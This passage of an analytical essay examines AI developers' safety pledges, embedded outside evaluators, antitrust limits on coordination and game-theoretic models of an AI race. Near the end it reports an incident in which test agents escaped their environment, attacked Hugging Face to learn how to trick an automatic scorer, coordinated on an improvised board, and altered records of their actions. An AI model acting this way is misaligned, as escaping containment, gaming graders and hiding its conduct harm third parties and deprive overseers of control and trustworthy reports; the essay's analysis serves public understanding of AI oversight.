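With a more elaborate proof, a company could in principle show that it has a program that breaks a certain method within a certain number of steps, while keeping the program secret. But it would have to state the claim precisely, including which method the program breaks, and Anthropic and OpenAI were not willing to reveal that.

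| Demonstration | What others learn | What stays hidden | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing the attack | That it works, and how | Almost nothing | Experts may misjudge an attack that nobody can run |
| Solving a challenge | The solver can break that example | The method | The solver may have used only a lot of computing power |
| Publishing a hash | Nothing until the document comes out | Everything until then | The company may open only its lucky guesses |
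| Zero-knowledge proof | One precise claim is true | The answer or program | The claim may be narrower than it sounds |

### Does a hidden ability reassure rivals or alarm them?

All these techniques make a claim easier to believe, but a rival that believes it may feel less safe. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to his country's critical infrastructure, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). A secret weakness in encryption is probably more worrying, because Chinese officials cannot tell which of their messages it exposes.

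One reassuring feature of the December announcement was that the NSA told everyone how to protect themselves. China can adopt post-quantum methods too, and each system that switches makes the secret less useful for spying. But switching doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later, and Chinese officials will assume that the NSA does the same.

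The announcement may also help rivals find the weakness, simply because they now know it exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search costs 100 and is sure to find any weakness, and that finding one is worth 500. A government that sees a 10% chance of a weakness expects a search to yield 50, less than it costs, so it doesn't search. After a believable announcement, it might put the chance at 90%, expect a search to yield 450, and start looking.

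China also seems able to look for weaknesses in cryptography. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a study in which Chinese models helped researchers find 63 weaknesses in post-quantum technologies, 25 of them critical. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials also worried that China might steal the companies' work, and that the government asked the companies to pause this research. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has pushed back on such reports. In their statement, the companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, so an American pause would not stop others from finding the same weaknesses.

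The United States could have done more to reassure China by telling it privately which systems to replace first, but that would also have told Chinese code-breakers where to look.

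## AI companies' promises to stop, to pause and to admit inspectors, 2018 to 2026

A company that has shown how powerful its systems are must still persuade others that it will be careful with them. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing under certain conditions. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safety measures fell behind, and in September 2026 to let outsiders observe its work. No law required these promises, so their value depends largely on what each company would lose by breaking them.

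### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was still a small nonprofit laboratory. Its founders worried that a race in the late stages of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would leave no time for safety. They defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

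If the leader of a race believed this promise, it could spend more time on safety, because its closest rival would soon be helping it instead of competing with it. But the charter names nobody to judge whether the conditions hold. OpenAI would have to decide whether a competitor was safety-conscious, close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI, and it has a commercial reason to decide that each condition is unmet.

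The clause still appears to be in force. OpenAI kept the charter on its website after reorganising its commercial arm in October 2025, and does not seem to have withdrawn the clause since.

It is harder to say whether anyone has met the trigger, because the clause is too vague to settle the question. Anthropic is the obvious candidate. In March 2025 it told the American government that it expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race, although Karpf does not admire the company. Someone who accepts Anthropic's forecast and its reputation for caution could argue that OpenAI should already have stopped. OpenAI could reply that it is just as close to AGI, or that Anthropic isn't careful enough to deserve its help.

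OpenAI has not stopped competing. It announced many new products on 29 September and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Keeping the promise could destroy much of that value, a greater loss than the embarrassment of ignoring it.

Employees might also refuse to follow directors who tried to enforce the clause. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and approached Anthropic about a merger. The talks failed, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The board had other reasons for dismissing him, but the episode suggests how hard it would be to make a successful company hand its work to a rival.

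### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was more precise. It sorted AI systems into levels of danger and listed the protections each level required. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to put the required protections in place. The policy allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

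Changing the policy was easier than breaking it, since Anthropic's board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026 it replaced the pledge altogether.

| | 2023 policy | February 2026 policy |
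| --- | --- | --- |
| When Anthropic would hold back | Whenever it lacked the safeguards that a model's level required | When it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant |
| Effect of rivals' behaviour | None, except in an extreme emergency | A careless rival close behind can be a reason to continue |
| What it promised in any case | The protections listed for each level | Public safety goals, regular risk reports, and efforts at least as good as its rivals' |
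| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company would not help anyone by stopping model training, and that binding itself alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, told TIME that the change was a sign that ways of measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with the technology. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. A pledge to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen that strong competition would make the pledge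 hard to keep.

Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing its promise, so it did not technically break it, but that makes little difference to a rival or government that had relied on the old wording. The change also did Anthropic little visible harm. Investors still valued the company very highly three months later, though its rapid growth may have concealed some loss of trust.

The new policy relied more on openness. Its first test was a risk report Anthropic published in February on the danger that AI systems would take over AI research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought was too small, too coarse and too awkwardly framed to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Still, METR could check the report and publish its criticism, whereas the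 2023 promise alone would have given readers nothing comparable to check.

### When voluntary promises can work

Kaplan's argument matches a result from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing well. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models companies that race for a prize and choose whether to take safety precautions.

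In a simplified version with invented numbers, two companies compete for a prize of 100. If both are careful, they share it. A company that skips precautions works 1.5 times as fast, so it beats a careful rival. Its winnings are also worth 1.5 times as much because it can move on to the next prize sooner, but it has a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. The table shows a company's expected winnings.

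| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company is careful | 50 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 75 | 37.5 |

Cutting corners pays better whatever the rival does, so both companies do it and get 37.5 each, although both would have got 50 by being careful. A company that promises to be careful by itself ends up with 0. *This is the position Anthropic said its 2023 pledge had put it in.*

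With these speeds, carelessness spreads and leaves both companies worse off whenever the risk of disaster is between a third and about 78%. Above that range, companies tend to become careful on their own. Below it, both do better by taking the risk, and a regulator who punished all risk-taking would only slow useful work.

Han and colleagues then let the companies sign an agreement to be careful, which takes effect only if both sign. Either the other company or an outside institution punishes a signatory that cheats. In the example, the punishment has to exceed 25, which is what a company gains by cutting corners while its rival is careful. Both then have a reason to sign, because 50 is better than 37.5. Companies can still stay out when the risk is low, so the agreement does not slow harmless work. Han and colleagues find that such commitments lead to good outcomes at every level of risk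 in a short race.

The model includes only the companies' own losses. If a disaster would also harm everyone else, a low risk to the companies could still be far too high for the public, and letting companies stay out of the agreement would be much less attractive. But the model explains why a promise to be careful needs rivals who make the same promise, a way to detect cheating, and a penalty for it, all of which Anthropic's pledge lacked.

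### One commitment and two proposals

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gives is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other is that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He wants companies to improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Employees of frontier companies also took up this aim in an open letter.

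Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
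3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to take regardless of what others did. It does not slow AI development, but it could help detect cheating on a later agreement that does. Anthropic had found promising to pause alone too burdensome, so it offered the part of an agreement that one company can supply by itself and left the more burdensome part until others join.

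Amodei's essay had an immediate effect on his main competitor. On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The companies accepted that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

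- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord mentions that governments might eventually turn these measures into law, but it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the Accord as if it had finished the job.

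The Accord fixed one fault of Anthropic's old pledge, since most of the leading American developers made the same promise on the same day. It included no penalty, though, and a company can satisfy it with much less than Altman had promised. An "independent external auditor" may see only what the company chooses to show. When OpenAI later announced its evaluators, it presented them as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out. He suspects that OpenAI was retreating from the stronger promise. *A weak promise that everyone signs can give a company an excuse to drop a strong one that it made alone.*

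### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company's staff may use a dangerous model for months before releasing it. Safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test from outside.

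On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's staff had begun working with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive information. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It hopes that outsiders who have seen the evidence can vouch for its conclusions.

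The first large assessment began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on it. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on computing power, staffing, test results and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

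METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The size of the acceleration is quite uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times the earlier rate or as high as 3, and its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it used models from all developers instead of only Anthropic's. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

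Anthropic was therefore speeding up while Amodei, its leader, wanted to slow frontier AI development, a contrast that AP (2026) put in its headline. Anthropic had not broken a promise, because it had promised to let evaluators in but not to slow down. But METR's finding made the gap between Amodei's argument and his company's conduct much easier to see.

METR also exposed a smaller gap, between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In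 its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic let METR publish these findings, which a company would rather keep private. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would undermine an effort to slow the race, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's account of the evidence.

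Redactions can weaken evaluators' ability to deter cheating. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a company gains 25 by secretly cutting corners and would lose 60 if the public found out. With a 20% chance of discovery, it expects to lose 12, so it cheats. If evaluators raise the chance to 70%, the expected loss rises to 42 and the company doesn't cheat. But if the company could redact half of what the evaluators would otherwise reveal, the chance would fall to 35% and the expected loss to 21, which is less than the gain, so it would cheat. METR's right to say that redactions affected its findings therefore matters, because readers can at least grow suspicious when a company hides too much.

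### OpenAI's narrower version

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

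Apollo and Transluce published their terms, which are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first assessment; access has continued | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed topics and pre-approved employees | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
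| Main limits on publishing | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can ask for redactions; Apollo needs confirmation of what employees say | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce can tell the public what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have authority over the company, will receive the full findings, including anything redacted from the public version.

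Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo sent six people to OpenAI. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the lack of confirmation limits the conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

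Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

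Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because it is voluntary and the assessors are good, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, though Altman may yet keep his word, since Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027. So far, OpenAI has received some bad press for falling short.

### Can a company choose its own inspectors?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf objects that the government requires those banks to accept supervisors, and that banks fear its fines. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent of people who earn far more. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so a poorly paid evaluator who sits beside its engineers and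 does similar work will eventually apply to join them.

Gyges (2026) adds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

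The comparison with Arthur Andersen, which Enron paid to audit it, fits some evaluators better than others. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better. METR does not depend on Anthropic's money, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its published reviews have repeatedly contradicted Anthropic, which makes it hard to believe that the company has captured it. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods, which may slow the movement of evaluators into jobs at the company.

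However, Gyges is right about authority. METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot fine it or stop a training run, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Ending it would hurt Anthropic, because METR would presumably announce that it had lost access, and customers and officials would wonder why. The promise therefore partly ties Anthropic's hands, but it binds the company least when there is something serious to hide, since a suspicious silence may then do less harm than a report.

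### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

Amodei notes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a deal to limit production as illegal, whatever the companies' motives. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to train models more slowly could look like such a deal, and so could an agreement under OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a rival.

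A concern for safety may not be a defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to badly designed and dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against it, because the law does not let an industry argue that competition itself is harmful.

Companies can still usually develop common safety standards lawfully, as the Accord's regular meetings are meant to do, provided that the standards do not become cover for dividing up the market. They can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and Congress could exempt certain safety agreements. Competition law explains why Amodei's second step needs the government, but it does not prevent a company from slowing down alone. Anthropic is still accelerating for commercial reasons and because Amodei fears that authoritarian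 states will build powerful AI first.

### What the companies gain

Promises can benefit a company by attracting staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply similar pressure. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and says it works best for a company in the lead.

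If he is right, breaking a safety promise does carry a penalty, because it would drive away some of the people a company needs most. The evidence is his account of his own company, though Altman's quick response to the September essay is consistent with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The loss of staff would also have to be large to deter a company. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and kept growing, so either few recruits had joined because of the pledge or few of those recruits minded enough to leave.

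Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Anthropic has to build frontier models to lead the Race to the Top, which pushes its rivals to build them faster too. If the safety practices at the "top" are still badly inadequate, as he believes, the race speeds up and the added precautions are not enough. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place, which Amodei partly concedes. Amodei answers that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does so, but not always.

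A company that makes a promise first can also shape the law. Amodei's November essay proposes that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and measures to pace frontier AI development. Anthropic already does some of this, so a law would impose more new costs on its competitors than on Anthropic. Karpf thinks every proposal benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise any that get in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He would rather regulators used the powers they have, and cites the former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, who thinks the agency could do far more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

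Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that wanted regulation only as a shield would probably ask for the opposite, so these positions count against the most cynical interpretation. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Amodei, strongly agrees with him on both points.

Amodei describes Anthropic's latest voluntary measures as first steps towards following the five principles before any law requires it, and hopes to formalise them over time. Until then, Anthropic can revise them as easily as it revised the 2023 pledge. He also writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. This promise is even broader than OpenAI's clause, but it has the same weakness, because the company that would have to stop also judges whether the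 condition has been met.

A law with fines could supply the penalty that the Accord lacks. It would bind every American developer, so none would have to be careful alone, but it would not bind developers in China. Amodei argues that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and that export controls can help preserve that lead.

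## Persuading rivals that AI could escape human control

A leader in AI that wants everyone to slow down has to give rivals beyond the reach of its laws a self-interested reason to do so, and the most obvious is the risk of misalignment. A rival that expects the winner to lose control of its AI has less to gain from winning and more to fear from a hurried race. This reasoning can persuade a rival that distrusts the leader's intentions, provided it believes the warning.

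### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a game in which two countries each make one choice, to develop AI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. A country that keeps the baseline pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of misuse, war or an AI that nobody controls.

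Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. If both governments think the cost of acceleration is only 10, each expects the following payoffs.

| Cost of 10 | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country holds back | 60 | 26 |
| Country accelerates | 74 | 50 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 if both had held back.

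Now suppose something convinces both governments that the cost is 40.

| Cost of 40 | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country holds back | 60 | −4 |
| Country accelerates | 44 | 20 |

A country still does better to accelerate if its rival accelerates, but it now prefers to hold back if its rival holds back. Abraham and colleagues call this trust dilemma a coordination game. The change happens when c exceeds the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 24 here.

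The model also implies how much trust each country needs. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 24/c. At a cost of 40 it needs to be 60% confident, and at a cost of 80 only 30%. Below 24, no amount of trust is enough. *Fear of AI can replace some of the trust that rivals lack.*

Convincing only one side doesn't help. If the leader thinks the cost is 40 but its rival still thinks it is 10, the rival will accelerate. The leader can predict this, so it will accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that both countries see the risks and rewards the same way.

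A warning can also backfire, because an AI powerful enough to escape human control would be very valuable to anyone who could control it. Suppose a warning raises a rival's estimate of the harm from 10 to 40, but also raises its estimate of the prize from 100 to 300. The gain from accelerating alone is now 84, and the countries are still in a prisoner's dilemma.

In another version of the model, the race lasts for many rounds and AGI may arrive in any of them. Careful development can then be worthwhile for what it earns during the race, even in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in the first table, and if each country commits to one pace, a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round means that a country holds back as long as doing so earns it at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 14 more per round. Restraint gets harder as AGI gets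 closer, as in Stafford and Trager's model of the nuclear bargain.

### Could self-interest stop the race?

People who call for an American crash programme to build superintelligence assume that the technology would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should be afraid to race.

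If superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage, its rivals have good reason to attack the project or steal its results. Only a very fast jump in ability could give a state such an advantage, because rivals would have time to match or attack anything slower. A fast jump also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Even if the project succeeds, the few people in charge of it would have enormous power over their own country, which could destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

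Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine.

Another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. In it, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard Chinese domination as no better than extinction, they will race. They would prefer to hold back only if they were more than 90% sure that China would too. The example leaves out the risks of war and tyranny, which would make racing less attractive. But one chance in nine is very far from 90%, and we can't tell from the argument which is closer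 to what leaders believe.

Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would let states check compliance with an agreement. This now looks doubtful, because Claude Mythos Preview learned to hack as a result of general improvements, and a commercial laboratory could approach superintelligence in the same way.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster would have to be for states to choose a moratorium out of self-interest. The paper sets the value of a safe victory at 1 and measures the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, on the same scale. In the model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses doesn't cause a disaster but may still win,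 so a "pause" here is closer to very careful development than to a complete halt.

The paper's formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable rivals:

| Situation | Both race | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause | Both pause whatever the other does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner takes everything | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but the outcome is less predictable | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
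| Loser still gets 30% of the prize | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

In the first row, restraint is possible only if a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Above a ratio of 8.9, a country pauses even if its rival is racing. A country never does this in the RAND model, because one reckless country imposes the full harm on everyone and a careful rival cannot reduce it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk depends on who wins, so a careful country avoids disaster if it wins.

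The thresholds change when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both chose the same pace, and the winner takes everything. Once C is above about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard can raise its own chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, so it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those two values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which the paper calls "subversion". To get the laggard to pause too, the leader therefore has to convince it of a greater danger than the leader itself would need to see before pausing.

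Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived danger is rising, citing open letters since 2023, opinion polls, the first international AI safety summit and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not what value Chinese or American leaders would assign to C. The paper appeared in May 2026, two months before an incident that gave those leaders something more concrete to consider.

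### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking problems. The agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July without OpenAI noticing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

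OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. They found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to the investigators, the agents already knew how to produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Early accounts had said instead that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Some agents also worked on altering the records of what they had done.

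This was misalignment, since OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill and the agents were pursuing a passing score. It is weaker evidence that a future system would try to take power. OpenAI had removed some of its usual safeguards for the test, and had given the agents very large budgets and some problems that may be impossible to solve. Still, nobody had told them to attack another company or hide their cheating.

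OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). But they received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, far more than outsiders usually see. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of related incidents across all the major AI companies.

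### Who changed their mind?

Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and said it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. Altman, who had been a leading supporter of faster progress, later said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare, and that he had discussed this with White House officials. His words alone would be weak evidence of concern, but OpenAI lost time in a close race by pausing.

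On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,200 people soon signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the statement doesn't call for a slowdown yet.

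The attack may not have prompted the statement, which doesn't mention it. The signatories worry that AI may soon automate AI research, and on 4 June Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause for much the same reason. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, suggested that many people felt a "general sense of uneasiness" with many causes. The attack probably brought the statement more signatures and attention, but nobody has shown that the statement would not have appeared without it.

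The Trump administration was not persuaded. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, because "the Chinese won't pause" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He added that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. In the RAND model's terms, Bessent saw almost no chance that China would hold back and an enormous prize for winning. Someone with those beliefs will race even if they accept that AI is dangerous.

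According to Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026), Trump had no concerns about extinction from AI. A few days later he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (The New Daily, *Trump*, 2026). The lawmakers behind three state AI laws took the warnings seriously and, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), urged the companies to agree immediately on a common pace. The White House Accord that Trump signed at the end of September contained no limit on speed.

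The Chinese reaction is harder to interpret. On 24 July the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?") (钟言, 2026). It described the attack in detail, said that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk, and blamed the United States for paying too little attention to safety. It concluded that countries should speed up AI governance, and certainly not refuse to develop AI.

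In November the journal itself printed an essay by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. According to a November LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

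In May the same journal had published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the frontier of AI development and the competitive landscape") (Yu, 2026), which treated faster AI development as a strategic priority. The November essay is strikingly different in tone, but the two articles have different authors and subjects, and the essay never mentions Hugging Face.

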